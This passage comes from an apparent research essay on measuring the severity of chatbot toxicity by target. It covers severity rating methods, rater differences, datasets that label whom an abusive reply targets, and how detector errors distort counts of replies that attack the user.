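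Giving a statement a lower target weight simply because it names no one can repeat the mistake that Waldron sees in Justice Black's objection. But these laws determine when a state may punish speech, which also depends on how much people trust the government with that power, so they don't provide alternative weights. The American rule could be right about free speech even if undirected hate does more harm.

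US law doesn't consistently favour the victims of personal attacks either. Motala shows that courts have often refused compensation for racial insults because they didn't consider the insults extreme enough. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) concerned a cross burned on a Black family's lawn. The Supreme Court struck down the city's ban on hateful symbols because it covered threatening symbols aimed at some kinds of groups but not others.

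The American tests also fit chatbots awkwardly. A chatbot's insult is clearly directed at its user, but it is unlikely to start a fight because the user cannot fight a chatbot. Only the part of *Chaplinsky* about inflicting injury still makes sense. A user can close the app, as people in the courthouse could look away from the jacket, but by then they have already read the reply they were waiting for.

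### One reader per chat, across millions of chats

Suppose a chatbot writes "Every [slur] is stupid" in 1,000 chats, and 5% of its users belong to the group. If the replies reach users at random, about 50 of the readers are group members. If only members feel distressed, the replies cause about 5% of the distress they would cause if every reader belonged to the group. For these replies to do as much harm as 1,000 personal attacks, most of the remaining harm would have to come from changed attitudes toward the group or its loss of standing, and the evidence for those effects is weak.

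Members of a group may be more likely than other users to see these replies, though, because they probably ask more questions about its history, religion or health. If biased answers are most likely in those conversations, far more than 5% of the readers could be group members. An evaluator who knew how often group members read such answers could estimate the distress much better than one who treated every statement about a group alike.

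A tendency to insult users and a tendency to attack groups can both repeat across millions of conversations, so the number of conversations doesn't by itself make one more severe than the other. But a thousand insults such as "You are an idiot" harm a thousand users separately, while a thousand statements about one group all concern the same people, whether or not they are users.

Some defenders of hate speech laws compare this harm to pollution. As Simpson explains the analogy, one small release of waste into a river may not hurt anyone in particular, but many releases can damage the river until people fall ill. Similarly, one reply might barely affect a group's standing, while thousands together seriously damage it. Simpson doubts that anyone has shown hate speech to work this way. If it does, no fixed weight for a single reply can be right in every case, because the harm of one more reply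 depends on how many came before it.

Harm from private chats may also build up differently from harm from posters. Everyone who passes a poster knows that others can see it too. A thousand users who each receive the same hateful reply may never find out about one another, so their attitudes could change without any visible threat to the group it demeans. If a newspaper then reports the pattern, members of that group learn all at once that a product their neighbours use has been demeaning them.

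Scores for individual replies can't show this pattern. Suppose two chatbots each produce 1,000 equally hateful statements about groups, but one spreads them evenly across 50 groups and the other directs them all at one. The average severity is the same for both. If harm to a group's standing builds up like pollution, the second chatbot could be much more harmful, and an evaluator would notice only by counting the statements for each group.

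## Measuring severity with human judgments

A target weight multiplies a severity score. Researchers usually get these scores by asking people how bad a text is, and the way they ask determines whether multiplying the answers makes sense.

### Ratings, comparisons and free numbers

The simplest method is an ordinal rating, in which a rater picks one of several ordered levels, for example from "not at all upsetting" to "extremely upsetting". These ratings are quick to collect, but they establish only an order. The step from level 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5, and two people who feel equally strongly may choose different levels.

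Pairwise comparison avoids some of these problems by asking raters which of two texts is worse. A statistical model then turns many such choices into gaps in severity. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two texts is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one over the other. If 73% of raters think "You are a stupid [slur]" is worse than "Every [slur] is stupid", the odds are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the gap is about 1. The gap reflects how consistently raters agree, so odds of 2.7 don't mean that the first text is 2.7 times as harmful. If nearly everyone agreed that it was very slightly worse, the gap would be large.

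Best-worst scaling gets more comparisons out of each answer. A rater might see the attack on the user, the attack on Daniel, the group statement and the mention, and pick the worst and the mildest. If they pick the attack on the user as worst and the mention as mildest, they have settled five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the attack on Daniel and the group statement unknown.

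Raters can also score severity with any number they like. If zero means no harm, a rater who gives one text 10 and another 20 has judged the second twice as bad, and a target weight requires this kind of ratio. But people use numbers very differently, and a few give enormous ones.

### How Measuring Hate Speech separates the rater from the text

Item-response scaling combines several ordinal questions into one score and adjusts for differences between raters. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used it in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* to place 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit on a single scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They recruited 11,143 raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

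The raters answered ten questions, or items, about each comment they saw. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists them: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanization, violence, genocide, attack or defense, and whether the comment is hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues combined the answers with a version of the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

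log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- **pₖ** is the probability that a rater chooses label k on an item, and **pₖ₋₁** is the probability of the label just below it.
- **θ** is the comment's hate speech score, which is what the researchers want to know.
- **δ** is the difficulty of the item. A comment normally has to be more hateful to get a high label for genocide than for insult.
- **α** is the rater's strictness, meaning how much it takes for that person to choose a higher label. Kennedy and colleagues call this the rater's "severity", which has nothing to do with the severity of the text.
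- **τₖ** is the difficulty of reaching label k from the label below.

In an invented example, a comment has θ = 2 and an item has δ = 0.5 and τₖ = 0.5. For a lenient rater with α = −1, the right-hand side is 2, so the odds of the higher label are about 7.4 to 1. For a strict rater with α = 1, the right-hand side is 0, so the odds are even. The two raters will often give the comment different labels, but its score, θ, is the same for both.

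This separation works only if raters label some of the same comments. Each person labelled 20 comments from the main collection and six from a reference set. If someone rates the same comments lower than other people do, the estimate of that person's α goes up and the comments' scores hardly change.

The resulting hate speech scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. Jigsaw's toxicity score had a correlation of 0.655 with these scores, and its identity attack score only 0.423. A language model that Kennedy and colleagues trained on the ten items had a correlation of 0.843.

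The model is limited for target weighting because each rater has a single α for all comments, so it can't represent someone who is strict about one kind of attack and lenient about another. Leets and Giles found this kind of pattern when Asian Americans rated explicit and indirect racist messages. If members of a group took statements about the group more seriously than outsiders did, but personal insults less seriously, α would average the two tendencies.

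### No item for who is addressed

None of the ten items measures whether a comment addresses the person it attacks. The public dataset labels the identity group that a comment targets, using eight broad categories and 42 subgroups, but none of the key columns listed on Hugging Face records whether the comment attacks "you", someone else or the whole group.

The examples that Kennedy and colleagues chose for their levels of hate speech mix all of these:

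| Level | What the example comment does | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Genocide | Wants every member of an ethnic group in Los Angeles deported or killed | A group |
| 4. Violence | Threatens to hang "you" and adds a slur | One person, apparently |
| 3. Dehumanization | Calls "you all" cockroaches and adds a slur | Several people addressed together |
| 2. Hostility | Tells a "useless immigrant" to learn the language | One person, apparently |
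| 1. Bias | Treats "They are arabs" as an explanation | A group |

Kennedy and colleagues put genocide at the top of the scale before collecting any ratings, because they consider calls for extermination the speech most directly connected to real-world violence. So although the top example is a group statement, it isn't evidence that group statements are worse. Both the target and the content change from level to level. Researchers could label the released comments by target and compare their scores, but they would still have to find personal and group attacks with similar content.

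The type of scale also limits what an evaluator can do with the scores. Kennedy and colleagues compare their scale to temperature, because differences between scores are meaningful but zero doesn't mean "no hate". Scores from −1 to 0.5 count as neutral or ambiguous, and lower scores as supportive speech or speech against hate. If an ambiguous remark scores −0.4 and an evaluator doubles the score because the remark targets the user, the result is −0.8, which makes the remark look less hateful. On this scale, an evaluator has to adjust for the target by adding to the score rather than multiplying it.

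### What people consider when they judge severity

Numbers don't show why people find one text worse than another. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people about their reasons. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation and platform policy, and 12 were ordinary social media users. Each participant sorted 20 cards labeled with categories such as "Hate Speech" and "Animal Abuse" from most to least severe, and explained the order.

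The explanations covered four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational (damage to reputation or relationships) and financial. The researchers also identified eight dimensions that affect how severe a harm is: perspective, intent, agency, personal experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability, and sphere (whether the harm happens in public or in private).

Two of these dimensions have opposite implications for weighting severity by target. Perspective means whether someone considers the person causing the harm, the viewer or the target. Participants usually thought the target suffered most, which favours a higher weight for attacks on the user. But they explained this by outcomes such as sexual abuse, injury and death, which are very different from a chatbot's insult.

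Some participants considered hate speech worse than bullying because it targeted a larger, vulnerable group, while bullying usually targeted one person. Others pointed out that a campaign by many people against one individual could be very severe. Neither argument applies when one chatbot insults one user.

Several other dimensions would matter once an evaluator knew who the target was:

- **Vulnerability:** participants judged harm as worse when it fell on children or on groups with less power in society. The same insult could therefore need a higher score for some users.
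- **Agency:** many judged harm as milder when the person had chosen to take part. This supports a low score for a requested insult.
- **Sphere:** participants disagreed about whether private or public harm was worse. A private message can leave someone isolated, while public harassment can drive people out of public discussion. The fact that most chats are private therefore doesn't settle whether their insults are milder.

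Scheuerman and colleagues used the card sort to draw out reasons, not to rank the categories. The cards would have been a poor way to compare targets anyway, because they overlapped and only one mentioned violence. The examples for "Targeted Attacks on an Individual Person" were bullying and harassment, while those for "Hate Speech" were slurs and encouraging violence against a protected group. "You are a stupid [slur]" fits both cards.

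### A survey in eight countries

Members of the same research team did collect numbers in a companion survey, *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person rated a random 33 of 66 types of harmful content, so each type got roughly 100 ratings per country.

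For each type, participants imagined seeing an example on Facebook, such as a post saying that people from a certain country are insects. They then said how much they would fine the person who posted it, how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, and how upsetting it was on a five-level scale. The severity score was the average of the fine and the spending, after some adjustments.

The way of asking made a huge difference. These are the results for the highest- and lowest-ranked types in the United States:

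| Measure | Images of child exploitation | Engagement abuse, such as clickbait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free numbers | 258,633 | 17,453 | 14.8 |
| Five-level scale | 4.68 | 2.48 | 1.9 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the five-level scale hides how much worse the worst content is. They are probably right, since nobody can answer above 5. The ratio of 1.9 also has no real meaning, because it depends on numbering the levels from 1 to 5. Numbering them from 0 to 4 would raise it to 2.5.

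The ratio of 14.8 isn't a direct measure of relative harm either. To make answers comparable across currencies and personal habits, the researchers subtracted each participant's lowest answer before rescaling the rest. If someone's fines ran from $50 to $100, a $100 fine would be 1.33 times a $75 fine, but after the subtraction it would count as twice as much. The subtraction doesn't affect the ratios of people who gave at least one answer of zero. Fines also depend on blame, not only harm, and it is hard to say what blaming a chatbot would mean.

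For personal attacks and group hatred, the answer depended on the country. The main article doesn't give an overall rank for harassment or for hate speech, but it lists types that stood out in clusters of similar countries:

| Countries | Attack ranked as more severe than elsewhere | Attack ranked as less severe than elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil and United States | Hate speech calling for exclusion | None listed |
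| Vietnam and Indonesia | Dehumanizing hate speech | None listed |
| Turkey | Harassment | None listed |
| Egypt | None listed | Harassment |

These results show only that Turkish participants ranked harassment higher than people in other countries did, not that they considered it worse than hate speech. The difference between countries makes it doubtful that one target weight would match people's judgments everywhere.

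Jiang and colleagues also asked everyone to judge content they had *seen*, which puts participants in the position of onlookers. Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu (2023), in *Online Harassment*, surveyed American adults using descriptions that put them in the position of the target, such as "Called you hateful names on social media based on your identity". Participants rated repeated harassment as more harmful than a single incident, but harassment by a group as no worse than harassment by an individual. "Group" here refers to the attackers, so the result doesn't show whether an attack *on* a group is worse than an attack on an individual. Combining the two studies wouldn't answer this either, because their questions and types of content differ too much.

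### How much the choice of raters matters

If members of a targeted group judge attacks differently from other people, a severity score will depend on who does the rating. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with 25,500 comments from news sites. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. Three pools of American raters each gave every comment five ratings. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither.

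The table shows each pool's odds of giving a more serious label, relative to the control pool. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of the differences are small. The largest is for threats, which both groups were more likely than the control pool to see in comments. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult, so members of targeted groups do not always rate comments more harshly.

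Pools of raters can disagree more about particular comments than their overall averages suggest. For about 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of a specialized pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly.

The study probably understates how much raters can differ over serious abuse. To protect the raters, Goyal and colleagues limited comments with high Perspective scores to 30% of the sample. Candidates also had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions "correctly". This may have removed people with unusual views, although the researchers left out ambiguous questions about the two groups. The results can't show whether the pools disagree more about personal attacks or group statements, because the insult question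 covers both.

Raters can also differ in how they use a scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, examined whether higher scores from a group of raters reliably go with more severe violations. Since nobody can observe true severity, they compared the group's scores with the verdicts of experts who followed written guidelines, and with the ratings of everyone outside the group.

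In a dataset of AI-generated images, the groups of raters that looked least responsive to severity differed depending on whether they were compared with experts or with the rest of the crowd. Compared with experts, Latinx and East Asian raters were the least responsive. For example, as East Asian raters' scores rose from 1 to 3, the share of images that experts considered unsafe didn't consistently rise. Compared with the rest of the crowd, Black raters were the least responsive. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss distinctions that matter to historically marginalized groups, while the experts' guidelines may cover them.

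An evaluator who dropped "unresponsive" raters could therefore remove the people whose judgment of an attack on their group is most relevant. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups. They also object to item-response models, including those like Kennedy and colleagues', because a single common scale treats real differences in perception as error. Kennedy and colleagues used measures of fit to help remove raters who seemed to give poor-quality labels. That is sensible for raters who click at random, but it could also remove some who consistently see the comments differently.

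### Ratings that take the user into account

A rater who knows nothing about the user may give a reply the same score whether that user would laugh it off or find it devastating. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about the user can matter. However, their study concerned advice on health and money rather than insults, and the judge was a language model, OpenAI's o3.

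The researchers collected advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge scored each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular user described in a profile. Professionals in health and finance wrote the profiles, which covered people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, a chronic illness and little social support.

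For highly vulnerable users, the average score fell from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the user's profile. For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed about the same or rose slightly. Including up to five facts about the user in the question helped a little, because the models could adapt their advice. But for highly vulnerable users, a gap of about one point remained between the scores with and without the profile.

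Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The instruction to judge safety for a particular user also encourages the judge to look for problems in that user's profile. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it could easily hold for insults too. "You're a failure" is probably worse for someone who has just told the chatbot about losing a job. For a statement about a group, the most important fact might be whether the user belongs to it. A weight based only on the wording would not account for the user's circumstances or group membership.

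### An experiment that would measure a target weight

Researchers could measure a target weight with matched attacks that differ only in their target. They could start with 60 attacks, including slurs, stereotypes and threats, and write each as a chatbot's reply to the same harmless question:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Second person | "You are a stupid [slur]." |
| Third person | "Daniel is a stupid [slur]." |
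| Group | "Every [slur] is stupid." |

Half the raters would belong to the targeted group. All raters would judge the harm to the same imagined user, a member of that group. Each rater would see only one of the three versions of each attack, chosen at random, because someone who saw all three might guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers.

The raters should judge each kind of harm separately, because one version could cause more distress while another does more damage to the group's standing. Separate labels are workable. In *When Words Wear Masks* (Singhal and Joshi, 2026), three annotators sorted 3,296 hateful posts by eight possible impacts, including psychological harm and the normalization of prejudice, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.79). That dataset can't supply the weight itself, because it covers only hate against groups, not personal attacks.

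To get ratios, the researchers could give one reply a fixed score of 10 and ask for the others relative to it. They would then analyze the logarithms of the scores:

log(severity) = content + target + rater

The target weight is the exponential of the difference between two target terms. If the second-person term is 0.4 higher than the group term, an attack on the user is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as severe as the matching statement about the group. Researchers would have to calculate the weight separately for members and non-members of the group, because an average could misrepresent both. For example, if members' judgments gave a weight of 1.1 and non-members' gave 1.8, the average would be about 1.4.

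The experiment would also test whether a fixed weight makes sense. Attacking the user might double the severity of a threat but barely change the severity of a stereotype. In that case, adding attacks would improve the estimate more than adding raters. Suppose the true difference varies between attacks with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. With 60 attacks, the standard error can't fall below about 0.04, however many people take part. An average weight of 1.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval at least as wide as 1.4 to 1.6.

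None of the studies above ran this experiment. The closest is the EEG study by Struiksma and colleagues, but it had no group versions and measured physical responses rather than judgments of severity. A rating experiment would be easier to justify ethically than one that subjected participants to realistic insults, because participants would know they were judging examples. For the same reason, it would measure how harmful people think an attack is, which may differ from how much it hurts to receive one.

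## Detecting whether the user is the target

An evaluator has to identify whom an output attacks before weighting its severity by target, and rude words don't reliably show this. For example, a user might write that their brother called them "a useless idiot" for losing a job, and ask whether he was right. The reply "He has a point" attacks the user without using a rude word, while "Your brother called you a useless idiot, and that was cruel" repeats the insult only to condemn it.

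Telling these replies apart takes four steps:

1. Find the demeaning content. "Useless idiot" is easy to spot, but "He has a point" is demeaning only because of the message it answers.
2. Find whom the content is about. In both replies, it is the person who lost the job.
3. Decide whether that person is the user. If the message had been about a cousin, the same replies would concern somebody else.
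4. Decide whether the reply uses the demeaning words or only mentions them. The kind reply reports the brother's insult, while "He has a point" endorses it.

Swearing alone doesn't show whether a message is toxic, let alone whom it targets. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, labelled 4,308 posts from video game communities. When a post criticized a game, they didn't count profanity as toxic unless the post also insulted, threatened or harassed a person, group or character.

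Telling whether the user is the target is easier in a chat than on social media. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, point out that some kinds of abuse can't be defined accurately without information about the author and the recipient. In a chat log, the evaluator at least knows that the chatbot wrote the reply and addressed it to the user.

### Why the word "you" is a poor test

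The simplest detector would look for "you" near an insult. These invented replies show how it can fail:

| Reply | Contains "you"? | Attacks the user? |
|---|---|---|
| "If you drink and drive, you're an idiot." | Yes | Not unless the user has just admitted to it |
| "The foreman shouted, 'You are a stupid [slur].'" | Yes | No, it quotes someone |
| "You are a coward," said by a villain in a story | Yes | Usually not |
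| "You're an idiot, Daniel," in an email drafted for the user | Yes | No, it attacks Daniel |
| "People like you are ruining this country." | Yes | Yes, and the user's group as well |
| "Only an idiot would ask that." | No | Yes |
| "Brilliant plan. What could possibly go wrong?" | No | Probably, if the plan was the user's |

An insult aimed at "people like you" is hard to classify because it targets the user as a member of an unnamed group. A detector that allows only one target per reply will miss either the user or the group.

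Role-play makes it even harder to tell whether the user is the target. If the user is playing the hero, the villain's "you" refers to the hero, even though the user is reading it. But if the villain starts mocking the user's real divorce, the attack also targets the user. Detecting this change requires the earlier conversation.

Research on the reverse situation, in which users insult chatbots, gives some evidence of how often such rules fail. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for hostility towards the assistant. Their 15 patterns for insults included "you are" followed by words such as "stupid" or "useless". A language model then checked 70 matching messages and classified only 21 (30%) as insults to the assistant. It rejected quotations, fiction, translation tasks and insults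 aimed at other people.

That 30% doesn't measure the effect of the pronoun alone, because some of the patterns matched words such as "idiot" without a pronoun. The researchers' check of the judge also didn't cover this category. Still, a rule that is wrong more than half the time is a bad way to label the target.

A general moderation classifier did worse at this task, which it wasn't designed for. Of 223 messages that it flagged for harassment or hate and that matched none of the researchers' patterns, only 18 (8.1%) were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked the chatbot to produce something toxic. Chatbots rarely make such requests, so the proportions would differ for their replies, but the classifier would still flag toxic text whether or not it attacked the addressee.

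Another shortcut is to assume that a reply attacks whoever it answers. *Context Matters* (2025) uses a dataset of 153,144 Twitter replies in which the target is the account that posted the original tweet. This is reasonable for studying who attracts abuse, but the same rule would count every abusive chatbot reply as an attack on the user, including "Daniel is an idiot" and "Every [slur] is stupid."

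### Using or mentioning an insult

Detectors can also err in either direction at the last step. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), language models almost always labelled sentences with explicit slurs as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), while human annotators made exceptions, for example when a writer quoted somebody in order to disagree. Gligorić and colleagues found the same mistake.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) shows the opposite mistake, in which a classifier clears real abuse. It tested simple word-based classifiers on 144 sentences mixing Hindi and English. Half used a misogynistic slur and half condemned its use. The researchers replaced every slur with the same placeholder, so the classifiers could rely only on the surrounding words. The best classifier cleared all 72 condemnations, but it also cleared 14 of the 72 real uses, though a modern language model might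 do better. An evaluator who tested only for false alarms would have given this classifier a perfect score.

A yes-or-no label for mentions may also be too crude. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, classifies the main context in which a slur appears, with categories that include quotation, discussion of the slur, recollection of a time someone used it, counterspeech and sarcasm. Quotations and discussions are normally mentions. A sarcastic slur still counts as a use, and whether it attacks anyone depends on the joke.

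It's unclear how far mentions distort overall toxicity figures. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) measured the toxicity of replies that objected to hate speech. Deleting quoted passages and replacing common slurs with "person" barely changed their average toxicity, which suggests that mentions were rare in those replies. Mentions are probably more common in chatbot replies, since people ask chatbots to translate, explain and summarize offensive material.

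The result also suggests that much counterspeech is itself hostile. Someone who replies "You racist idiot" is objecting to racism and also attacking the person they are answering. If a chatbot says this to a user who has made a racist remark, the user is the target, regardless of the provocation.

### How datasets label targets

OLID, a 2019 dataset of 13,240 tweets, popularized a three-level scheme for labeling offensive language. As Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues describe it, annotators first decide whether a tweet is offensive, then whether an offensive tweet has a target, and finally whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. The scheme separates "Every [slur] is stupid" from "Daniel is an idiot", but it uses the same "individual" label whether the target is the person being addressed or a third party like Daniel.

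Detecting whether abuse targets the person addressed matters even on Twitter. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) counted 46.85% of the abusive tweets in the OLID dataset as second-person, against 36% about other groups and 16% about other individuals. The 46.85% figure depends on treating second-person wording as an attack on the person addressed.

Their own dataset labels who is targeted, as chatbot evaluation needs to, but it covers users' messages. Annotators read 6,837 messages to three older conversational systems, with some of the preceding conversation, and labelled the target of any abuse as a group, the system itself or another individual. The system was the target of 92% of the abuse. Annotators agreed more on whom a message attacked (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on how severe the abuse was (0.46). Replacing the "system" label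 with "user" would give a workable set of labels for chatbot replies.

In Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues' collection, CAD is the dataset that separates the addressee from other people. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) built it from Reddit posts and describe it in *Introducing CAD*. They also label non-hateful slurs and counterspeech, and treat both as non-abusive. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues instead count counterspeech as abusive if it is itself hateful. Their rule suits target weighting better, because counterspeech such as "You racist idiot" would otherwise get no target.

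A more recent dataset, TRuST, is much larger but has no label for attacks on the addressee. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, combined existing datasets into nearly 300,000 texts and had students label 11,498 of them. The labels record whether a text is toxic, which of 24 categories describes its target (23 social groups or "no target"), and which words make it toxic. The table shows how well different models reproduced the target and word labels. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

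| Model | Target group (F1) | Toxic words (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained on TRuST | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems of late 2026 perform. The models identified the target group better when they were shown similar labelled examples. Some of the remaining errors may be real disagreements, since agreement among the students was 0.66 on the target and 0.55 on the toxic words.

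Even a perfect score on TRuST wouldn't show that a model can tell when the user is under attack. Under its guidelines, annotators had to assume that they knew nothing about the speaker or the audience, and had to label attacks on individuals as "no target". "You always suck" is an example of toxic language in the guidelines, but these rules would make its label "no target". About 1,580 of the hand-labelled texts are toxic with no target, and they include both insults to individuals and swearing at nobody in particular.

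Without knowing the audience, annotators also couldn't tell whether "you" meant the reader, whether the reader belonged to the group, or whether two friends were joking. According to the guidelines, recognizing some microaggressions (small, often indirect slights) would require that knowledge. Annotators also had to label a text non-toxic if it had an obvious harmless reading, which a sarcastic compliment usually has.

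This is how the datasets would classify three kinds of attack:

| Dataset | "You are an idiot" | "Daniel is an idiot" (Daniel is absent) | "Every [slur] is stupid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Individual | Individual | Group |
| CAD | Person in the conversation | Person outside it | Group |
| ConvAbuse | The system, if a user says it | Another individual | Group |
| TRuST | No target | No target | The group's category |

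### Replies that offend the user

DiaSafety was an early attempt to label attacks on users directly. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) divided unsafe replies into personal ones, which harm the user, and non-personal ones, which mainly concern other individuals, groups or society. Personal unsafety includes attacks on the user, but also unqualified medical advice and replies that ignore a risk of suicide. The attacks fall under "offending user", a category with 878 unsafe examples and 643 safe ones.

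Most of the dataset's conversations came from Reddit, so people wrote many of the replies that the dataset treats as a chatbot's. For the "offending user" category, three annotators imagined being the user and judged whether the reply would offend them, and the majority decided the label. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50).

The researchers wanted replies that were offensive only in context. They removed any reply that scored above 0.3 on the toxicity classifier Detoxify, then had annotators remove replies that seemed unsafe on their own. One such reply is "Aren't you?" in answer to a user who has called the chatbot a troll. "You're just being a real dummy" belongs to a separate category for openly unsafe language. Testing a detector on only the "offending user" examples would therefore leave out the most obvious attacks on users.

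Given only the reply, Perspective detected 6.3% of the unsafe replies in DiaSafety as a whole, and Detoxify detected 5.3%. These rates are low partly by design, because the researchers had used Detoxify to remove the replies it could recognize. The rates show that these tools miss attacks that depend on context, not that they miss 94% of all attacks.

Adding the user's message raised the figures to 62.3% for Perspective and 58.5% for Detoxify, but many of those messages were toxic themselves, and the tools also flagged far more safe replies. The F1 scores for unsafe replies were 57.7% and 56.9%, not much better than the 48.1% from random guessing.

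Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset, and its results are better evidence that context helps. Its F1 for "offending user" was 63.0% given only the reply and 85.2% given the user's message as well. The test set was a tenth of the dataset, so these figures come from about a hundred offensive replies at most. The improvement is still large, and it makes sense because some replies, such as "Aren't you?", mean nothing without the user's message.

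In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put eight models in a situation that could provoke insults. Simulated users asked for harmless help and, in most conversations, became more abusive over five messages. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had permanently ended the conversation in 24 of 48 cases, while four other models never ended one.

The researchers recorded whether each model withdrew, stayed available, kept working or objected to the user's tone, but not whether it insulted the user back. Claude Fable 5 objected to the tone in 47 of 48 final replies. Relabelling the 2,240 replies for attacks on the user would be a useful test, partly because a detector would have to distinguish "I won't respond to insults" from an insult.

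### When the user asked for it

If a user asks for a roast and the chatbot replies "You are an idiot," the user is still the target, although the request can reduce the harm. An evaluator should record the request separately instead of marking the insult as aimed at nobody. Anyone who disagrees about how much requests matter can then recalculate the results without relabelling the replies.

A user's request for an insult probably removes most of the harm when the user is the only target, the insult stays within what they asked for, and they haven't since asked the chatbot to stop. Someone who wants jokes about their haircut hasn't agreed to jokes about their dead father. Someone who asks for an abusive message to another person can't consent on that person's behalf. A requested slur may amuse the user and still demean everyone else in the group it refers to, although that matters less if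 nobody else sees it.

Some users' requests to be attacked shouldn't excuse the reply at all. A user who describes harming themselves and then asks the chatbot to list everything wrong with them may well want an attack, but the request is a reason to worry about them. DiaSafety's guidelines treat a reply as unsafe if it agrees with or deepens a user's extremely negative ideas, and they make no exception for users who ask.

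Banter is harder to identify than a requested insult, and Culpeper and colleagues' raters rarely all agreed on it. Friendly teasing earlier in the chat is some evidence that the user would welcome more, but an angry insult from the user isn't, and DiaSafety includes cursing back among the ways to offend a user. The user's next message can help show how they took a remark, though people sometimes laugh at remarks that hurt them. If the conversation doesn't settle the question, it is better to label the remark "unclear" than to guess.

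### How detector errors distort the count

Even a fairly accurate detector can give a misleading count when attacks on users are rare. Suppose a toxicity classifier has flagged 1,000 outputs, of which 20 attack the user. A second detector is then used to find those attacks. It correctly marks 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly marks 5% of the other outputs (its false-positive rate).

| | Marked as attacking the user | Not marked | Total |
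|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the user | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Doesn't attack the user | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 marks, or 27%, are correct. The evaluator would report that 6.7% of flagged outputs attack the user, when the true figure is 2%.

The errors also make improvement look smaller than it is. If the developer halved the number of real attacks to 10, the detector would mark about 9 of them and about 50 other outputs. The total would fall from 67 to about 59, a drop of only about 12%.

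An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (marked rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the evaluator assumed a rate of 4%, the result would be 3.1%, and at 6% it would be 0.8%. Measuring a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 hand-checked outputs that don't attack the user. These should come from the same kind of conversations as the ones being evaluated, because a detector that works well on customer service chats may fail on role-play.

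The same problem affects older results. Sun and colleagues used Detoxify and their own classifiers to test chatbots of the time, and reported that a medium-sized version of Blenderbot offended users in 4.5% of its replies to difficult messages. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate could produce a similar figure for a chatbot that never offended anyone.

Zeng and colleagues corrected their count differently, by multiplying the number of flagged messages by the share of flags that proved correct when checked. This reduced their estimate of mistreatment, which includes attempts to pressure the assistant as well as insults, from 3.00% of user messages to 0.90%. The method removes false alarms but can't add missed cases. In the example above, it would give 18 attacks instead of 20.

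One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four, though none of the four was an insult. The sample was small and not properly random, but if it were typical, the detectors would have missed far more cases than they found.

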